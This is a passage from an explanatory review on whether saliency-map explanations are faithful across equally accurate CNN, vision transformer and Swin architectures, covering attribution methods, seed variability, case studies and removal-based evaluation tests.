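# Faithfulness of saliency explanations across neural network architectures of equal accuracy

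## What is a saliency map, and what makes one faithful?

A saliency map gives each pixel or patch of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to a neural network's output. Software usually overlays the scores on the image as a heat map, so a radiologist who receives the verdict "malignant" also sees which regions are supposed to have influenced it. An explanation method is the procedure that computes the map from a network and an input. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen such methods on eight networks.

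A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it marks what the network actually used. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models. With images, the difficulty is clearest when comparing two networks. Both may classify the same test images equally well, yet their maps may highlight different places and score differently on tests that remove pixels, add noise or retrain the network.

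### Three kinds of network

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the correct class tends to get the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class scores highest, so it depends only on the classifier's outputs.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs, and its responses form a grid, called a feature map, that keeps the layout of the image. Later layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones, so each position gathers information from a larger area while the grid shrinks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made very deep CNNs easier to train by having blocks of layers learn a correction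 to their input. The resulting networks, called ResNets, had up to 152 layers and became a standard point of comparison. A ResNet ends by averaging each feature map over all positions and computing each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. This last step, from internal features to class scores, is called the readout.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which uses self-attention instead of convolutional filters. The model cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, called a token, that includes a code for the patch's position. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens. The model then adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch. In every layer, self-attention replaces each token with a mixture of all tokens, near or far. The mixing weights form a matrix,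 $W = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})$, where $Q$ and $K$ are learned projections of the tokens and $d$ is the length of each projected vector. Row $i$ holds the share that each token contributes to token $i$. After the last layer, the model computes the class scores from the class token alone.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer that reduces the resolution of its patch grid in stages, as a typical CNN does. It restricts attention to small windows, by default 7 × 7 patches, and shifts the windows by half their width in every second layer so that information can cross the borders. Between stages, it merges each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring patches into one, so a 224-pixel image ends up as a 7 × 7 grid, the same resolution as in a typical ResNet. Its classifier averages this final grid instead of using a class token. Because Swin combines a transformer's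 attention with a CNN's readout, it is a useful test case for separating the effects of the two.

Networks this different can reach almost the same accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured 87.76% accuracy for a large ViT and 87.54% for a large ResNet, after training both on the same 303 million other images. Two networks have matched accuracy if their scores on the same test set differ by no more than a stated tolerance. These two are matched at a tolerance of half a percentage point.

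### Five ways to compute a map

The oldest of the common methods starts from a linear model. If the score of a class is $S(I) = w^{\top}I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ tells how much the corresponding pixel of the image $I$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the weights of that approximation:

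$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map is the absolute value of the input gradient $w$ at each pixel. For a colour image, it is the largest absolute value across the three channels. Computing $w$ takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

A gradient saliency map measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$, the whole output is due to $x$, but the gradient is zero.

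Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, for instance a black image, to the actual input $x$. If $F$ is the network's output and $i$ a pixel,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the line crosses the slope between 0 and 1, and $x$ gets its full credit of 1. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method requires between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations and a choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even where darkness is the evidence.

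Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $H^k$ of a late layer, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each map to get its weight $\alpha_k$, and add up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial H^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k H^k\Big)$$

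The ReLU keeps only positions that speak for the class. The result is a coarse grid, which the method then enlarges to the size of the image. For one kind of network the weights are more than an approximation. Suppose the readout averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum, as a ResNet's does:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}H^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k H^k_{ij}$$

Swapping the order of the sums splits the score exactly into one contribution per position. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $H^k_{ij}$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU equals these contributions up to a constant factor. This special case is the earlier method CAM. The split is exact only for the last step, because each position in a late layer already depends on a wide area of the image.

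Attention rollout belongs to transformers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to trace how much of each input token reaches the later layers. They average the attention matrices of a layer $\ell$ over its parallel copies, or heads, to get $W^{(\ell)}$. Because each layer also passes its input along unchanged, they mix in the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts, and then multiply through the layers:

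$$R^{(\ell)} = \left(\tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I\right)R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The map is the class token's row of the final $R$, laid out as a grid of patches. Rollout needs no gradients, only attention matrices that connect all the patches to a class token. It gives the same map for every class. It also ignores everything a transformer does besides attention, and Abnar and Zuidema urge caution for this reason. On a small six-layer language model, rollout's scores in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out single words, against 0.29 for raw attention. On a larger sentiment model, they compared rollout with input gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.13. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's hidden states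 evolve.

RISE treats the network as a sealed box. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with thousands of random masks, record the class probability $f$ for each masked image and average the masks, with the probabilities as weights:

$$M(p) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(p)]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x\odot m_n)\,m_n(p)$$

Here $m_n(p)$ is the value of mask $n$ at pixel $p$, and $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. A pixel scores high if the class probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. RISE draws the masks on a small grid, enlarges them smoothly and shifts them at random, which avoids hard edges and keeps the number of possible masks manageable. The method is model-agnostic. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it runs identically on every architecture. However, a single map requires thousands of runs of the network, and the result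 depends on how the network responds to partly blackened images.

| Method | What it needs | CNN | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients down to the pixels | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, and a baseline | yes | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | A late grid of features and the gradients there | yes | with adaptation | yes |
| Attention rollout | Attention among all patches, and a class token | no | yes | no |
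| RISE | Outputs for masked inputs | yes | yes | yes |

Adapting the method to the ViT requires arranging the patch tokens back into a grid and choosing a layer slightly before the last. In the last layer, only the class token affects the score, so the gradient at the patches is zero.

### Faithful, plausible, well placed, stable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that people's judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) say that a faithful saliency map should identify all the regions that substantially influence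 the output, and no others. Any explanation simplifies, so some error is unavoidable, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Localisation, the overlap between a map and an object or lesion that someone has outlined, is a common measure of map quality, but it measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that recognises a car partly by the road it drives on. A map that marks the road would be faithful to the network but would score poorly on localisation, because the road lies outside the outline of the car.

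A network that recognises Bangla sign language provides the opposite case. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps focus tightly on the fingers, where a person would expect the evidence to be, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and some of the area around it. Yet when the network received only the region marked by Grad-CAM++, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The paper concludes that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and that the sharper maps are less faithful. This test penalises any compact map because it removes more of the image, so the figure probably overstates the gap between the methods. Even so, the Grad-CAM++ maps left out most of what the network needed, despite looking precise.

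An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Stability is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Max-Sensitivity is the largest relative change found under small disturbances, so a lower score means a more stable map. A method that produced the same map for every image would score perfectly but explain nothing. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, attention rollout on a ViT had a Max-Sensitivity of 0.090, the lowest of any method on any of the eight networks. But the highest point of its maps fell inside the box around the object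 in only 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Neither result establishes whether the maps are faithful. Maps that miss the object could still be faithful if the ViT relies on the background. Instability doesn't prove a map unfaithful either, because a small disturbance may change what the network relies on even when its prediction stays the same.

### Why accuracy does not fix the explanation

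Suppose each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are both 1 in positive cases and both 0 in negative ones. Network A outputs $x_1$, and network B outputs $x_2$. Both classify every case correctly, and they will give identical outputs on any test set from the same source. At the input (1, 1), the correct saliency map assigns all importance to $x_1$ for A and to $x_2$ for B. The input gradient gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and so does Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0). If RISE's masks hide each feature independently half of the time, RISE gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of ½ for A. This is the same ranking, but the unused $x_2$ gets ½ because $x_1$ is also visible in half of the masks that show $x_2$.

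This is hard to reconcile with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find beneath much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. But A and B make the same predictions on every input in the data, and a method that gave them the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. The assumption is safer for networks whose outputs agree on every possible input, which Sundararajan and colleagues call functionally equivalent. A and B are not functionally equivalent, because the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, gets a 1 from A and a 0 from B. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than agreement on the data, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on a fifth of the images.

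Selvaraju and colleagues met something close to the two-feature case when they trained a CNN to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on further pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with a different mix. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the network had used gender as a stand-in for profession. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, test accuracy rose to 90%. A network that relied on clothing might have scored no higher on the original pictures. The maps were implausible as an account of what makes someone a nurse, but the improvement after this change is good evidence that they were faithful. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior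 in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that judge whether images are authentic, makes the general point in its title that behaviour does not single out one explanation.

### Three possible causes of a difference

When two equally accurate networks get different maps, or maps that score differently on a test, the reason may be that the networks use different evidence. If so, a good method should show that difference.

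A third network can illustrate two other causes. Network C outputs $2x_1$ up to a ceiling of 1, which is Sundararajan's function on a different scale. It uses the same feature as A and gives the same answers on all the data. The table compares the three networks at the input (1, 1). The last two columns show the output after removing the feature that Integrated Gradients rank highest, first by setting it to 0 and then by setting it to ½, a neutral grey.

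| Network | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | Output with 0 as fill | Output with ½ as fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | ½ |
| B: $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | ½ |
| C: $\min(1, 2x_1)$ | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The input gradient shows the evidence A uses but not the evidence C uses, because C's output is flat at this point. This illustrates the second possible cause, that the explanation method works less well on one network than on another. For methods that look inside the network, this can also happen in another way. Sundararajan and colleagues require that functionally equivalent networks always get identical maps, a property they call implementation invariance. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, a method without this property may carry traces of the architecture into the map. Input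 gradients have the property. Grad-CAM depends on a chosen inner layer and rollout depends on attention matrices, so neither is guaranteed to have it.

The last column shows the third cause, a test that treats the networks unequally. A and C use the same feature, and Integrated Gradients gives both the same correct map. The test replaces that feature with a grey fill, which halves A's output but leaves C's unchanged, because C responds to grey as if the evidence were still there. C's map therefore scores worse, even though it is as correct as A's. Errors of this kind, in which a network reacts to the fill itself and not only to the loss of evidence, are called missingness bias.

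In real networks the causes are hard to distinguish. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered data from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving method, so they turned to axioms. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, encountered this problem with two CNNs that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Both reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the nine classes) of 0.901, but their Grad-CAM maps rarely agreed even on which quarter of the wafer mattered. Two observations suggest that Grad-CAM represented these networks poorly, although the disagreement could also arise if the networks used different evidence. One network's maps showed nearly the same blob in the same corner for every wafer, whatever the defect, and it is hard to see how a network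 could tell nine patterns apart from one corner. For the other network, Grad-CAM marked the lower left of a wafer with a defect in the middle, while covering up parts of the image in turn showed that the network was sensitive to the middle. This second observation rests on a single wafer.

To check, Jia and colleagues ran RISE on all their networks. If a gap in scores appears with each network's usual method but shrinks under RISE, the usual methods are the likely source. The check is less reliable for the third cause, because RISE blackens parts of the image just as many removal tests do, and a network that reacts oddly to black will do so in both. Later sections cover the three causes in turn, starting with whether equally accurate networks rely on different evidence, followed by the tests and then the explanation methods.

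## Do equally accurate networks rely on the same evidence?

No test case could distinguish networks A and B in the earlier example, because their two features always agreed. The agreement doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 1 and correlate at $\rho$, and the task is to predict their average from noisy records of it. A network that outputs $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ has a mean squared error that exceeds the lowest possible one by

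$$2(1-\rho)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, a network that uses only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ does 0.005 worse than the best network. If the noise also has variance 1, a thousand test cases would not reliably distinguish either network from the best one. Yet the correct maps for the two networks differ as completely as those of A and B.

### The Rashomon effect and underspecification

In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can have about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He had trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, using new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture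 of the data.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues at Google called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns depends on factors other than the data, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training images or the built-in tendencies of the architecture. They worried that these models might behave differently in use, for instance on images from a new type of camera.

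Neither idea implies that architecture is the main reason equally accurate networks get different saliency maps. Any arbitrary choice in training may lead to a different solution, so a comparison of architectures needs a baseline.

### How much maps differ between seeds

Training the same architecture with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, gives a different network. If two such networks produce different saliency maps, a difference between two architectures is informative only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. In 2022, Matthew Watson, Bashar Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Noura Al Moubayed reported that networks with identical architectures can produce distinct explanations. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured the size of this effect for several explanation methods in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*.

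They trained 30 copies each of three CNNs: ResNet18, ResNet101 and VGG19, an older design without the ResNets' correction blocks. One of their two main datasets was Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On it, the 30 ResNet18 networks reached validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so they were matched within two percentage points. For every image, the researchers computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and then took the ratio of the two lengths:

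$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

When the SNR is below 1, the part of a map that depends on the seed is larger than the part that all the networks share. The SNR also roughly indicates how similar two individual maps are. The dot product of two maps from different seeds averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and the squared length of each averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of identical shape, is therefore about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. The table lists the ratios for Imagenette, with this approximate similarity in parentheses. Of the two methods that are new here, LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, and SHAP divides the output among the pixels using a rule from game theory.

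| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 (0.15) | 0.386 (0.13) | 0.327 (0.10) |
| Input gradient | 0.585 (0.25) | 0.589 (0.26) | 0.444 (0.16) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 (0.34) | 0.695 (0.33) | 0.577 (0.25) |
| LIME | 0.919 (0.46) | 0.997 (0.50) | 0.982 (0.49) |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 (0.36) | 1.171 (0.58) | 1.253 (0.61) |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.370 (0.65) | 2.363 (0.85) | 3.171 (0.91) |

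Only Grad-CAM gets above 1. Part of its advantage comes from the form of its maps. For a 128-pixel image, the last feature grid of a ResNet has 4 × 4 positions, so the maps can't differ much in detail. Because the maps contain no negative values, even two unrelated ones have a positive cosine similarity. The ranking still matters for comparing architectures, because two Integrated Gradients maps from different architectures could have a similarity of 0.3 and be no less similar than two from the same architecture.

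The baseline also depends on the architecture, but in no consistent direction. Grad-CAM maps are more repeatable on ResNet101 than on VGG19, while input gradients are less repeatable. In a separate experiment on small pictures of clothing, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many simple designs. Adding filters to each layer raised the ratio for input gradients, while adding layers, ReLU or another nonlinear step lowered it. Random choices made during training also contribute to the variation. When all the ResNet18 networks began from the same weights and differed only in these choices, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, still below 1.

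Networks trained from different seeds may rely on different evidence. After viewing many maps in sequence, Woerl and colleagues suspected that the networks focused partly on different features of the same class, and that the maps also contained background noise. For one picture of a golf ball, the area marked by a single network's gradient barely overlapped with the area marked in the mean map. They selected such examples by hand for their variability and didn't alter the images to test whether the marked areas mattered. The examples therefore show how much maps can differ without any change of architecture, but not whether the network or the explanation method causes the difference.

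### Six networks that predict authenticity ratings

Icaro Re Depaolini and Uri Hasson made both comparisons, between seeds and between architectures, in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. Their networks predicted how authentic people find an image, rather than detecting fakes. They used AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated separately for authenticity and quality. From the original 2,400 pictures, they removed 1,033 whose prompts had asked for something unrealistic, such as an illustration, leaving 1,367.

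They took six pretrained CNNs, froze their weights and trained only a small network on top, called a head, to predict the average rating. Five of the CNNs (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3) had been trained on labelled images. The sixth, Barlow Twins, is a 50-layer ResNet trained without labels by matching altered versions of the same image. They trained ten heads for each CNN, each with a new seed and a new split of the images into training, validation and test sets.

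Because people disagree about authenticity, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with the average rating. DenseNet161 reached 0.63, Barlow Twins reached 0.62, and the other four models ranged from 0.50 to 0.56. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins also had similar typical errors, at 7.48 and 7.10 points on a 100-point scale.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Same, with quality held constant | Grad-CAM correlation between seeds | Grad-CAM overlap between seeds, top 5% of pixels | LIME correlation between seeds |
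|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Maps agreed well across seeds of the same CNN but not across different CNNs. To compare CNNs, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten Grad-CAM maps and correlated the averages. The correlations were positive but moderate among the four networks outside the VGG family, and the two VGG networks produced maps unlike the rest. Averaging ten maps shrinks the seed-dependent part by a factor of about three, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement. LIME maps agreed even less.

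The third method, pixel masking, sets a small square around each pixel to zero and records how far the predicted rating falls. Its maps were nearly uncorrelated between architectures, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the two VGG networks, but for some images the correlation was above 0.5. Masking takes about two hours per image for all 60 trained heads, so the researchers used one head per architecture and had no seed baseline. Pixel-level maps are also much less smooth than Grad-CAM's, which lowers correlations even when two maps mark roughly the same area.

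The design may exaggerate the contrast between seeds and architectures. Ten heads on one frozen CNN share the same feature maps and differ only in the weights Grad-CAM gives those maps, so some of the 0.99 agreement comes from the shared maps. When Woerl and colleagues retrained whole networks, the similarity of Grad-CAM maps was between 0.65 and 0.91 by the rough conversion above. These values are not on the same scale as a correlation, but they are a better guide to how much an architecture's maps vary when the whole network is retrained.

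The second complication is that the matched networks no longer predicted the explained images equally well when their Grad-CAM maps were computed. Re Depaolini and Hasson had first pruned each network, removing feature maps when doing so improved its predictions for those images. On the same images, the pruned Barlow Twins networks reached a correlation of 0.80 and the pruned DenseNet161 networks 0.65. These are not test scores, because the pruning used the ratings.

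LIME explains a network only as well as its linear model reproduces the network's outputs, and here the linear models accounted for between 44% and 60% of the variance in those outputs. Low agreement between LIME maps may therefore come from the variance that the linear models missed.

A different part of the study shows a difference in evidence without using any maps. People's quality and authenticity ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity quite well by tracking quality. Partial correlation tests for this. It measures how closely two quantities vary together once the linear effect of a third has been taken out of both. With $A$ for the authenticity rating, $\hat A$ for the network's prediction and $Q$ for the quality rating,

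$$r(A,\hat A \mid Q) = \frac{r(A,\hat A) - r(A,Q)\,r(Q,\hat A)}{\sqrt{\big(1-r(A,Q)^2\big)\big(1-r(Q,\hat A)^2\big)}}$$

VGG19's predictions correlated at 0.56 with authenticity and 0.63 with quality, although it was trained only on authenticity. Authenticity and quality correlated at 0.84, so a network that tracked only quality would be expected to reach 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53 on authenticity, close to VGG19's 0.56. The partial correlation with authenticity, controlling for quality, averaged 0.03 over VGG19's ten heads and 0.01 over VGG16's, neither distinguishable from zero. EfficientNetB3 predicted authenticity slightly worse than the VGG networks but had a partial correlation of 0.20. Barlow Twins had 0.24 and DenseNet161 had only 0.16, so even this matched pair probably differed in how much each network relied on quality.

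The VGG result is more secure than the results for the other four networks. The quality ratings are noisy, with a reliability of 0.76, so controlling for them doesn't fully remove the influence of quality. The values between 0.15 and 0.24 may therefore overstate how much those networks captured about authenticity beyond quality. Partial correlation supports the claim that the VGG networks used different evidence, and their unusual maps fit that claim. But the correlation concerns a property of the whole image, so it can't confirm that any particular map marks the right pixels.

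Accuracy on a single image also does not help to identify a dependable map. Re Depaolini and Hasson found only weak correlations, from −0.14 to 0.10, between the error on an image and the agreement of its maps across seeds, and none was significant. They had expected better predictions for images whose maps agreed. Combining the six networks improved the predictions, which suggests that the networks carried partly different information.

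### Changing the input to test the maps

When two networks' maps disagree, an experiment can test whether the networks rely on different evidence or a map is faulty. The experiment removes each map's highest-ranked region in turn from the input of both networks. For networks A and B, removing $x_1$ reduces A's output from 1 to 0 and leaves B's at 1, and removing $x_2$ does the reverse. This pattern would confirm that the networks rely on different evidence. If both networks' outputs fell by about the same amount whichever region was removed, the maps would have exaggerated the difference. Both networks must receive the same edits, and both must be able to process the edited input normally.

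A study of X-ray diffraction shows why such a check is needed. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes two networks that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from its diffraction patterns. One network had first learned from ordinary photographs, while the other had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained further on the same 250 experimental patterns. Attention maps and robustness tests indicated that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second concentrated on the Bragg reflections, the sharp peaks that a crystal's regular spacing produces at certain angles.

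The news report describes the two networks' accuracy as high and similar but gives no figures, so it is unclear how closely they matched. It attributes the difference in the evidence they used to pretraining and mentions no difference in architecture. On that account, this would be a case of underspecification in which pretraining, not architecture, determined which evidence each network used.

The attention maps alone would be weak support for this account. *SPEAR* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining models of materials data, warns that explanations in this field often point to the wrong part of the data or follow signal intensity instead of marking the relevant peaks. A map that marks the background could therefore come from a network that relies on the peaks. The robustness tests are more informative because they examine how predictions respond to changed inputs. The most direct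 test would alter the background while leaving the peaks intact, then alter the peaks while leaving the background intact. If a network relies on the Bragg peaks, its estimate should survive the first change but not the second.

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed interventions to compare three detectors of synthetic speech, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. All three use the same pretrained speech network, WavLM, but differ in the readout that turns its features into a score. The standard measure of error is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes accepted equals the percentage of genuine recordings rejected. On the same test set, AASIST and SLS are closely matched at 4.06% and 3.98%, while CA-MHFA's rate of 5.26% is about a third higher than that of SLS.

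The researchers used Integrated Gradients to score each 20-millisecond frame of a recording, with the average features of genuine speech as the baseline. Three of them listened to 100 selected recordings and labelled the stretches with the highest scores. They concluded that AASIST relies mainly on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on short flaws in individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum. Individual recordings did not always follow this pattern. In the one they show as an example, AASIST's main cue was an "s" sound.

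To test these descriptions, Staněk and colleagues edited all the test recordings in four ways. Each table entry gives the equal error rate after the edit, followed in parentheses by the share of fakes that the detector accepted at its original threshold, both in percent.

| Edit | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 (4.06) | 5.26 (5.26) | 3.98 (3.98) |
| Features of silent frames moved towards genuine silence | 5.08 (99.99) | 5.32 (5.50) | 4.54 (47.01) |
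| Features of loud speech frames replaced by those of their neighbours | 17.81 (22.41) | 5.17 (5.12) | 4.03 (5.64) |
| Sound between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz weakened | 4.53 (3.97) | 5.55 (4.83) | 4.53 (4.30) |
| Loud and quiet passages brought closer together | 6.78 (4.61) | 7.67 (3.86) | 7.32 (4.18) |

After the first edit, AASIST accepted practically every fake once their silences resembled genuine ones, which appears to confirm the account of this detector. However, its equal error rate, which allows for a new threshold, rose by only about one point, so almost all the scores, for real and fake recordings alike, must have moved towards "genuine" together while their order hardly changed. Silence therefore strongly influences the level of AASIST's score, but the detector could still separate fakes from real speech nearly as well with the silences altered. Some of the original evidence may have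 survived, because the edit kept 10% of each silent frame's features.

The results of the second edit conflict with the maps. If CA-MHFA depends on flaws in speech sounds, smoothing over the loudest ones should harm it most, yet its error fell slightly. AASIST, which supposedly detects background sound, failed instead. Staněk and colleagues suggest that CA-MHFA may have switched to other consonants and word boundaries. That is plausible, since the loudest frames tend to be vowels and the maps had highlighted sounds such as "s". They propose that AASIST treated the smoothing as a sign of forgery, which should mainly have made it reject more genuine recordings. Such rejections did rise, from 4.06% to 8.73%, but accepted fakes rose much more, to 22.41%, so AASIST also seems to have lost evidence it needed.

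These results show that the detectors respond differently, even if the saliency maps are not faithful. AASIST and SLS have almost the same error rate, but one edit quadrupled AASIST's error and barely changed SLS's. There is much less evidence for the descriptions of what each detector relies on. Both edits that affected the detectors differently changed internal features, and WavLM mixes information across time, so the features of a silent frame may carry traces of the speech around it. The other two edits changed the sound itself, and all three detectors reacted to them similarly. Combining the three scores lowered the best equal error rate only from 3.98% to 3.77%, which suggests that the detectors fail on many of the same recordings, particularly heavily compressed ones. The results also cover only one trained version of each detector, so it is unclear how much of the difference would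 appear with another seed.

*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) tests more directly whether detectors rely on speech or background. It uses recordings that combine speech with environmental sound, either of which can be real or synthetic. A detector that relies on the speech should flag synthetic speech over a real background and pass real speech over a synthetic one, while a detector that relies on the background should do the opposite. This comparison requires no saliency map, and because every recording contains both components, there is no need to choose a replacement for removed audio.

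## What do removal tests measure, and can two networks' scores be compared?

A removal test uses the saliency map to choose what to alter, a choice that researchers had to make themselves when testing the speech detectors. The test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how far the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall steeply. This works for comparing two maps of one network, provided the network can handle images with pieces missing. Comparing two networks is harder, because the fall also depends on each network's initial confidence and on how it reacts to missing pieces of any kind.

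### Deletion, Insertion and correlation

Deletion begins with a map computed once, on the intact image. The test sorts the pixels from the highest score to the lowest and replaces them with the fill in $K$ equal steps. After each step it runs the network again and records its confidence $f$ in the original class. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the area under the resulting curve is

$$\text{Deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

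The procedure is also called pixel-flipping, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). Summarizing the curve as a single area can hide its shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran the test on two CNNs and filled the gaps by inpainting, which extends the surrounding image into them. Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest initial fall, but its curve then levelled off. The review associates this pattern with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. A steep early fall can therefore mean that the test has misled the network rather than removed the evidence.

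Insertion starts from an image $y^{(0)}$ made entirely of fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The formula is the same, with $y^{(k)}$ in place of $x^{(k)}$, but a larger area counts as better.

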